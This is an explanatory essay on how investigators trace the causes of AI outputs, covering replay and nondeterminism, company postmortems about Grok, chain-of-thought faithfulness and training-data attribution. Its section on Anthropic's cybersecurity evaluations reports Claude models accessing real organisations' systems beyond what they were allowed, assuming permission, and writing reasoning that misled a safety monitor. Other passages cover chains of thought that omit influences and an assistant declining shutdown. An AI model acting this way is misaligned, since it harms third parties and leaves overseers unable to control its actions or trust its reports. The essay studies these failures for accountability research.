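Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer where mistakes could be more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. This seems sensible, but complete logs of everyone's conversations are a privacy risk. Since there are ordinary reasons to delete text or never record it, a missing transcript is weak evidence that a company is hiding something.

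### Who holds what

In the refund case, three parties each hold part of the material. The shop is the deployer, meaning the business that offers a product built on the provider's model.

| Material | Customer | Shop | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Her own copy | If it records text | Until it deletes them |
| Shop's system prompt and the retrieved policy | Nothing | If it records them or keeps old versions | As part of the input, until it deletes that |
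| Model version | A product name at most | The name returned with the answer | The weights, if it keeps old versions |
| Seed, routing and batch size | Nothing | A seed, if it set one | If its serving stack records them |
| Training data, rewards and change logs | Nothing | Nothing | If it keeps them |

An investigator may need records from both companies. The shop knows that its search found two policies and ranked the old one first, while the provider sees only the text that the harness sent. The provider may know which machine ran the request, which the shop doesn't. The investigator can match the two sets of records if both include the same identifier, such as the response identifier that OpenTelemetry recommends recording. A conversation identifier can also work. Ezell and colleagues note that users can include one when they report a problem to OpenAI, which lets the company find the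 logs.

Users have more of the evidence when an AI agent works on their own computer. They may know which accounts and permissions they gave it, how their browser was set up and which software they had installed.

### Replaying the conversation

An investigator can rerun the recorded input through the system and check the output. According to Ezell and colleagues, this requires the complete input, the exact model version, settings such as temperature and seed, and the same runtime environment. It may also require the harness code. The investigator should give the model the documents from the original conversation, because a new search might find only the current version of a policy.

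The same input often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces these differences mainly to changes in how many requests a server processes together.

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

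A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for each token. To save time, the server handles several customers' requests in one batch and divides the work among the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU). When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, the software may split a sum between several cores that would otherwise be idle, then add up the partial results. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the last digits of the total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and every later token is then computed from a different text.

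A model can answer the same prompt differently because its output can depend on the other requests the server is processing, which a customer neither sees nor controls. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. Many engineers had attributed the variation to chance differences in which GPU core finishes first, but Thinking Machines Lab explains that the computation that produces a model's answer normally contains no step that depends on this order. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

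The lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and when it ran the test again, all 1,000 answers were identical.

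The fix makes the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Providers can therefore offer repeatable answers if they accept slower processing.

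Like batch size, the number and type of GPUs can significantly change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper. The problem is worse for models that write a long chain of thought, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to different reasoning and sometimes a different conclusion.

Rounding can explain a wrong answer only when the model's top choices were nearly tied, or when an earlier near-tie had already changed the sentence. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.8 and "90" a probability of 0.2, a difference in the last digits will not reverse their order.

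### What a replay can establish

If the replay regularly gives "90 days", the recorded input, weights and settings are enough to produce the error. The investigator doesn't need to assume a machine malfunctioned that day, but she can't rule it out, since a malfunction could have produced the same words. She also doesn't know yet whether the old policy, the customer's wording or the effects of training were responsible, because all three are present in every run.

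But she can now reproduce the problem and run a counterfactual test of the policy file, the customer's wording or the system prompt. She cannot remove a web page from the training data in this way. If the provider has kept the previous version of the model, she can run the same input on it to test the effect of the whole update, but not of its separate parts.

A replay that doesn't reproduce the original answer is harder to interpret. Engineers may have since repaired a fault, but it's also possible that the recorded input is incomplete, the provider has changed the model, or the original answer was rare.

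Even at temperature zero, many replays can fail to reproduce a rare answer. "New York City" appeared in 8 of the 1,000 Feynman runs. If that had been the disputed answer, an investigator who replayed the question 100 times under the same conditions would have about a 45% chance of never seeing it.

Even that assumes the same mixture of batch sizes. If she sends one request at a time to an otherwise idle machine, the batch size never changes. At temperature zero she will then probably get the same answer every time, so 200 runs would be no more evidence than one. The 200 clean runs that outweighed the dashboard and the denial in the earlier example count as separate tests only if the sampler makes a new random draw each time.

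A failed replay would mean much more if the provider had used the repeatable software during the original conversation and had saved the input, the seed and the exact versions of the model, software and hardware. A single mismatch would then show that the record was wrong or that something in the system had behaved differently. If the provider turns on the repeatable software only after a complaint, every replay will give the same answer, but it may not be the answer the customer received.

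## How much weight can an explanation from the company or from the model bear?

When nobody can replay a conversation, an investigator has to rely on explanations. The refund customer might get one from the shop or the provider, in a letter or a postmortem, and another by typing "why did you say 90 days?" into the chat. Both are self-reports, but they are unreliable for different reasons. A company usually knows more than it publishes and has reasons to be selective, while a model may have no information about the cause and will usually produce an explanation anyway.

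### What a company has at stake

A company that explains a harmful output is writing for people who may sue it, regulators who may fine it and customers who may leave. Saying that its managers approved the instruction that caused the harm would give a plaintiff evidence, so a bug that engineers have already fixed is a much safer cause to report. The company can also cite trade secrets as a plausible reason to withhold the details that would let anyone check its account, since competitors would also like to see its training data and reward design.

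For these reasons an admission deserves more weight than a denial, but companies often mix the two. Suppose an assistant starts making political remarks, and the provider says that an employee changed the system prompt without permission. The provider is admitting that the prompt changed and denying that management wanted the change. As an invented example, the provider might say this with probability 0.8 if an employee acted alone, 0.4 if managers approved the change and regretted it, and 0.01 if nobody changed the prompt. The statement would then be 80 times as likely if an employee acted alone as it would be if the prompt never changed, but only twice as likely as it would be if managers approved the change. An investigator should accept that the prompt changed but keep an open mind about whether managers approved it.

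An explanation deserves more weight if it contains claims that could turn out to be false. It should identify the specific change, not just "an update", and include when the change started and ended, so that others can check those times against the dates of the bad outputs. It should also include the share of requests affected, because a fault in one request in a thousand cannot explain something that every user saw. Ideally it implies a prediction that outsiders can test, for instance that the bad answers will return if someone restores the old instruction. The company can also release the prompts, transcripts or test counts it relied on. Explanations that attribute the behavior to a training reward, such as OpenAI's postmortem on its models' frequent mentions of goblins, are harder to test because outsiders cannot rerun the training.

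### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI had to explain Grok's behaviour twice in two months. In May, after the chatbot's unprompted remarks about South Africa, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized modification to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to Gizmodo, it added that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

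Grok's replies on X are public and dated, so anyone could check whether the strange ones began after 3:15, the stated time of the change. But xAI did not disclose who made the change or exactly how it altered the prompt, so nobody outside the company could restore the instruction and test it. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI also did not say whether the same change caused a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll.

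xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after users found that Grok's instructions stopped it from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, in answers about who spreads misinformation, an episode PolitiFact recounts. A second unauthorized change in three months is believable if the company's controls were weak. It is also what an outsider would see if the company routinely blamed employees.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought old instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations", which are tests that remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour changes, and had identified three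 lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

Ablations are counterfactual tests, so xAI was claiming the right kind of evidence. But in its statement, xAI didn't report how many posts it tried, or how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line.

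The times in the explanation can be checked. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. on July 7 is 3 p.m. on July 8, or 6 p.m. on the US east coast, which fits Engadget's report that Grok's replies stopped that evening. If the explanation is right, a collection of Grok's posts should also show very few posts of this kind before 11 p.m. on July 7.

Even if it does, another prompt change may also have contributed. PolitiFact reports that over the July 4 holiday weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt to tell it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) quotes Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who dated this change to Monday, July 7. The published change and the accidental one therefore came within a day or two of each other, and both pushed Grok in roughly the same direction.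 To separate their effects, someone would have to run Grok on the same posts with both sets of lines, with each set alone, and with neither.

Outsiders knew about the weekend change because xAI had kept its promise to publish the prompts. Published prompts also let outsiders test a model's general tendencies. According to The Decoder, The New York Times questioned Grok under successive versions of its prompt, and by July 11 the updates had moved its answers further to the political right on more than half of the questions.

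Publishing the prompts did not help outsiders check the lines that xAI blamed. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people who are politically correct appears nowhere in the history of published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, so it contains what someone remembered or chose to post, which may differ from what the model received.

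| | May explanation | July explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change named | An edit to the prompt, without its wording | Old instructions back in use, with three lines quoted |
| Times | Start | Start and duration |
| Share of replies affected | Not given | Not given |
| What outsiders could test | Start time, against dated posts | Start and end, against dated posts; the three lines, if they had the same model and harness |
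| Data released | Current prompts, after the event | A new prompt, but no test counts |

The July explanation is clearly better. The three lines probably contributed, since a company gains little by inventing embarrassing instructions and quoting them. But we have only xAI's word that they were the main cause and that they returned by accident.

A few days later xAI explained a different problem in a way that outsiders could test more easily. The company said that when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and that when they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) links to the resulting prompt change on GitHub. Anyone with access to Grok could ask the same questions before and after the change and compare the answers.

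### Asking the model

In a reply to one user about the July episode, Grok wrote that a bug, since fixed, had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts", Engadget reports. This agrees with xAI's statement but is hardly independent support for it, because xAI had published the statement on X, where Grok could read posts.

A model answers "why did you say that?" the way it answers any other question. The harness sends it the conversation, ending with the new question, and the model writes a reply. This process doesn't look up what caused the earlier answer. If the customer asks why the assistant told her 90 days, a likely reply is that it relied on outdated information, because people often explain mistakes that way. A different model given the same transcript might well write the same thing.

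A model's explanation can also come from the wording of the question. Willison relays a report from a user who asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the chatbot, to show its system prompt and got a message saying it couldn't. The user then asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes." Willison later added that the cause may have been a display bug that hid text containing certain formatting tags. Whatever the cause, the "Yes" was weak evidence because the question had suggested it.

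Models may have some access to their own processing. When a model explains an earlier answer, its network can use internal values it computed for the earlier text, so information about what caused the answer could in principle reach the explanation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes named the concept, but usually did not. Noticing a planted concept is also much easier than working out which of several ordinary influences decided an answer.

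### What the chain of thought leaves out

The chain of thought looks more promising because the model writes it before the answer. If a model writes "the policy file says 90 days" and then answers 90 days, a reader naturally takes the statement about the file as the reason for the answer.

A model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment as a test of the naive picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The experiment refuted that picture, but it did not show that the reasoning has no influence on the answer.

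Newer models trained to reason at length before they answer still often leave out what changed their answer. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't more likely to be a faithful one. This account of the study comes from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download.

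Young asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, the rate was higher for hints that appealed to the wish to please the user (53.9%) than for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

These figures are less precise than they look. The same input can produce different answers even at temperature zero, so in some of the cases Young counted, the answer may have changed by chance, with no influence from the hint for the model to acknowledge. Deciding whether a chain "acknowledges" a hint also takes some judgement. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

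In the refund case, these rates determine how much an investigator can learn from a chain of thought that never mentions the old policy. Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that the policy did or did not cause the answer, and that the model's chain of thought mentions such a document 10% of the time when it had no effect. If it mentions the document 25% of the time when it did have an effect, the lack of a mention lowers her probability that the policy caused the answer only from 50% to about 45%. If that rate is 89.9%, her probability falls to about 10%. She would need to know the rate for this particular model and for retrieved documents, which may differ from the rate for hints in a quiz.

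Most customers never see the full chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning text with the visible answer in 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. Only the reasoning text mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, the visible answer mentioned it in just under a third, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the answer will therefore miss most of the influences the model wrote down, and the provider may be the only one with the text that records them.

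*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these experiments ask too much, because no short narrative could include everything that happens in a large network, and leaving out a hint is therefore different from misreporting the reasoning. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it does not help an investigator who wants to know whether a particular document changed the output. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that many research papers treat the chain of thought as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers it examined. A doctor who reads such an explanation probably wants to know what influenced the output, which the explanation might leave out.

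METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a stronger case for the chain of thought. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that the chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares it to a scratchpad for tasks with many steps. If the model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, a reader can see much of the work. Dhoot found support for this in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but when using a hint required real computation, they followed it without disclosure at close to the baseline rate.

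The refund answer belongs with the simple hints, because a model can copy "90 days" from a file or from memory without working anything out. If the customer had asked for a partial refund that depended on three dates and a discount, an investigator could probably have learned much more from the chain of thought about where the error came from.

Chains of thought may also become less useful over time. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had lower monitorability. Training that scores the reasoning text can contribute to this, because a model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had accidentally scored reasoning text in a fraction of its training runs. Outsiders could not have discovered this by reading the resulting chains of thought.

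### Anthropic revises its account

In July 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests against fictional targets. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, said that Claude had "believed" the real systems were part of the simulation. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The evidence for the belief was largely the models' own reasoning text, in which they kept describing the internet as simulated, so the company's explanation rested on the model's. An operational failure was also less damaging to the company than an alignment failure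 would have been, and the report came out one week after the review began.

By August 31, Anthropic was less sure. It wrote that the models might have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep their original belief, and it listed questions it had not yet answered. On September 9, it withdrew the July inference and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs solely on the basis of Claude's statements. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

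One of the tests behind this change used fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident. During the incident, the model's tools had returned outputs containing clues about where it was. Researchers showed each output on its own to a fresh copy and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

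So the model could recognise the clues, which is strong evidence against simple ignorance. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access, and a careful human who trusted that prompt would also have discounted some of the clues. The researchers also asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the subject unprompted.

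The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points, inserted a question and sampled the model's replies. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, up to 88% of its replies acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and it fell close to zero before partly recovering late in the run. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators supposedly would not see.

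Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another incident, gave answers that depended even more on the question. When asked whether it was authorized to access its target, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. A company could therefore publish either answer as the model's view.

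Anthropic then showed the Mythos 5 transcript to the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as if it were their own, and asked them similar questions. They admitted to biased reasoning almost every time, while Mythos 5 did so only about 23% of the time. The newer models were right about the transcript, but they had not done the reasoning they admitted to. An admission like this is an assessment of the text, and an investigator should weigh it like any other reader's assessment.

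Resampling gave the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Researchers returned to a chosen point in the run, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue many times. When they added stronger evidence that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the new evidence. If its professed belief in a simulation had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have made the behaviour less frequent.

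The belief did matter, though. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The July account was therefore partly right, since the model stopped when it was certain the target was real, even though strong evidence had not been enough to stop it.

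The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. That model had recognised that its target was a real company, and further proof made little difference. It acted against the target in about 69% of runs before the edit and 67% after. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's assumption that it had permission seems to have mattered much more than any belief that it was in a simulation.

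Resampling also weakened the most hopeful part of the July post. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic had therefore drawn encouragement from one run that was apparently atypical, although the company points out that the model might have stopped later in the other runs.

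Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the internal values that a network computes as it processes text. One tool translates these values into short written descriptions, and another measures how closely they resemble the pattern that usually precedes a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. With the second tool, Anthropic found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation and 8.2% in comparable sentences. Anthropic treats this as weak support for hidden doubts, partly because the first tool can produce false descriptions. These results alone would not have justified withdrawing the July claim.

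Anthropic says that it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling seems to give better evidence of what caused an output, because it is a counterfactual test that doesn't depend on the model's knowledge or honesty. Its main weakness is realism, since another Claude model had to simulate the tool outputs in the longer reruns. Other language models also graded many of the results, but grading errors matter less when the same grader scores both conditions.

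A model's account can mislead software as well as people. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the reasoning text led the monitor to treat them as having no real stakes. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

These tests concern what influenced the models during the incidents. Anthropic also searched the training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, but it found one likely contributor. Before release, it had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, researchers continued training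 from the same midpoint with a larger set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released one. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. This admission is more convincing than anything in the July post because it goes against the company's interest and is supported by a comparison, but nobody outside the company can repeat the training.

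Outsiders can check some of the rest. Anthropic published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can count how often the model recognised that it was on the real internet. Only people with access to the weights can examine the activations.

Anthropic had also missed an incident in its July post. The company reported reviewing 141,006 test runs, but the AI agent it used to find runs that might have had internet access overlooked some of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The overlooked runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, although the July post had dated the earliest incident to April.

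Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is some evidence that the search works, though a reviewer that reads the models' reasoning could be misled by it in the same way as the monitor.

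## Could an outsider trace an output to training data?

Anthropic could compare versions of Mythos 5 because it had the training data, the code and the machines. Someone who suspects that an old returns page in the training data made the assistant say "90 days" would want a similar comparison. She would retrain the model from scratch without the page, keep everything else the same, and count how often each version gives the wrong returns period.

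### The price of training again

One retrained model would not be enough. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two models can differ even if they learned from the same text. Removing any text may also change a model a little. The investigator therefore needs several models trained with the text in question, several trained without it, and controls that lack the same amount of randomly chosen text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, followed this plan with 275 models, five trained on the full data and 270 with different sentences removed. The training took about 5,700 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

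Those models were small. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports GPU-hours for single training runs of larger models, though these are still modest by commercial standards. A model with 1.7 billion weights took 790 GPU-hours to train on 100 billion tokens, and one with 3 billion weights took 6,300 GPU-hours on 500 billion tokens. Training time grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text as the second one would need about 630,000 GPU-hours per run. A test with ten models on each side would need twenty runs, or about 12.6 million GPU-hours.

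The investigator must also decide what to remove. If the collection contains ten copies of the old policy, removing one may not change the output, because the model can still learn the policy from the other nine. She would have to find all ten and remove them together.

Even with enough money, an outside investigator could not retrain a closed model, because she has neither the provider's training text nor its training code. She could only train a different model and study that one. Researchers have developed cheaper substitutes for retraining, but most of these also require access that an outsider lacks.

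### Searching the data for the model's words

The simplest substitute is to search the model's training text for the words in its output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For a typical answer from the largest of these models, the tool takes about 4.5 seconds to search 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

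It is this fast because the developers indexed the text in advance. The index lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so the program can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. For each position in the answer, the program looks up the longest stretch starting there that also occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and rarest stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

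The refund answer was 31 tokens long, so the tool would keep only two stretches of it. "You have 90 days" is short and made of common words, so the tool would probably keep other stretches instead. If it did keep this one, the phrase would match a huge number of pages, and the tool would show ten of them at random.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents affected the output. An old returns page would be in the collection whether the model learned "90 days" from it, learned it from other shops' pages or was rewarded for generous answers, so finding the page barely helps an investigator choose between these explanations. A match with a long, unusual passage is stronger evidence, as with the New York Times articles that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce, but the investigator would still have to rule out that the harness had just fetched the text.

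Finding no match also proves little, because a model can learn a fact from one wording and express it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments of more than 15 it often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name broke the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same method to an OLMo model's moral judgements. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself, so the part of an output that people most want to explain may have the fewest matches.

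### Influence functions

Influence functions try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and it estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example z,

influence of z = −∇log p(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on the example, a number that is high when the model predicts the example badly. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The minus sign is there because training on the example moves the weights in the direction that reduces its loss.

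H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around the final weights. In directions where the loss curves sharply, one example can hardly move the weights, because even a small move would raise the average loss a lot. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push in those directions. The first term, the gradient of the output's log-probability, converts the movement of the weights into a change in how likely the output is. The ᵀ means that the lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up.

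Suppose a model has a single weight. Raising it increases the log-probability of "90 days" at a rate of 0.5 and reduces the loss on the old returns page at a rate of 3, so the gradient of that loss is −3. If the curvature is 2, the influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−3) = 0.75. With 1,000 pages in the training data, a second copy of the page would raise the log-probability by about 0.75/1,000, making the answer roughly 0.08% more likely. Removing the page would have the opposite effect.

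This calculation can't be done exactly for a real model. With 52 billion weights, the Hessian has almost 3 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with much smaller tables. This made it possible to apply the method to models of that size, when the previous record was 300 million weights.

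In one test, researchers looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many texts. It also fell to almost nothing when a text's key phrases came in the reverse order from the reply's, so a page that says "90 days is our refund period" might get almost no credit for an answer that puts the refund period first.

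Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that their formula assumes training has reached the point of lowest loss, whereas developers usually stop earlier. In practice, the method estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model slightly to fit one example better while keeping its other behaviour nearly the same. This is not the same as leaving the example out from the start, since it might have mattered most early in training. They also acknowledged that they searched only a fraction of the training data and did not cover the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

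### How well the estimates match retraining

The best check is to retrain many models on different parts of the data and see whether the estimates predict how their outputs differ. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) did this by fine-tuning 400 copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the 400 models perfectly, and 0 would be no better than chance.

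| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, step by step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Unlike the others, MAGIC, a method from 2025, treats the training run as one long calculation and works backwards through every step to find how the output depends on the weight given to each example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single such calculation predicts how removing any group of examples would affect one output. MAGIC also works on bigger models than GPT-2, at least for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues used it on a model with 7 billion parameters they had trained on 130 million tokens, much of it about biology. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and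 retraining reduced the model's performance on a biosecurity test about 20 times as much as removing 10% at random.

But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the training run, and even companies that release their models' weights, such as the makers of Llama and Qwen, usually don't publish those. Outsiders can use MAGIC on fine-tuning they do themselves, but for the original training they have to use the methods at the bottom of the table.

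Those methods do especially badly in situations that resemble the refund case. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents each answer came from. Some of the facts were rules that sent objects to different queues depending on a single property, much as a returns policy might treat coats differently from shoes. On these rules, no influence method in its standard form found more than 32% of the right documents. On simpler facts, EK-FAC found 70% when one document stated each fact but only 45% when 50 did. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%. Keyword search did well throughout, though partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

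Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the scores treat words a model has learned well. The standard gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact so thoroughly that p is 0.99, this factor cuts the token's contribution by 99%. The few tokens that state the fact then have little effect on an average over the whole document. When the researchers dropped the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

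They also tested the improved scores on a different set of facts by retraining the model. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% for the documents that the standard version ranked highest. So the improved scores find text that affects accuracy, but the model kept more than half of its accuracy without that text.

Other evaluations are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in the weights need not change the model's behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical feature. After checking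 that only the first model had learned it, they tested whether the influence scores pointed to the missing sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or feature.

An investigator can use such scores to list training examples that may be responsible for the output, but she then has to confirm them by removing them and retraining the model. Confirmation can take far more computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the influence scores took 190 hours on a cheaper type of chip, while the models used to check them took 5,700 hours.

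### Was this page in the training data?

An outsider who cannot see the training data might at least try to find out whether it contained a particular page. Membership tests for this rely on how models tend to give text they were trained on a higher probability than other similar text.

Most of these tests need the probability of each token, which many commercial services do not reveal. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) and a few other recent papers try to use only the generated text. Broadly, the tester gives the model the start of a document, collects its continuations, and judges whether they suggest that the model was trained on that document. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) says most earlier methods either depend on such hidden values or become unreliable when applied to a different type of text.

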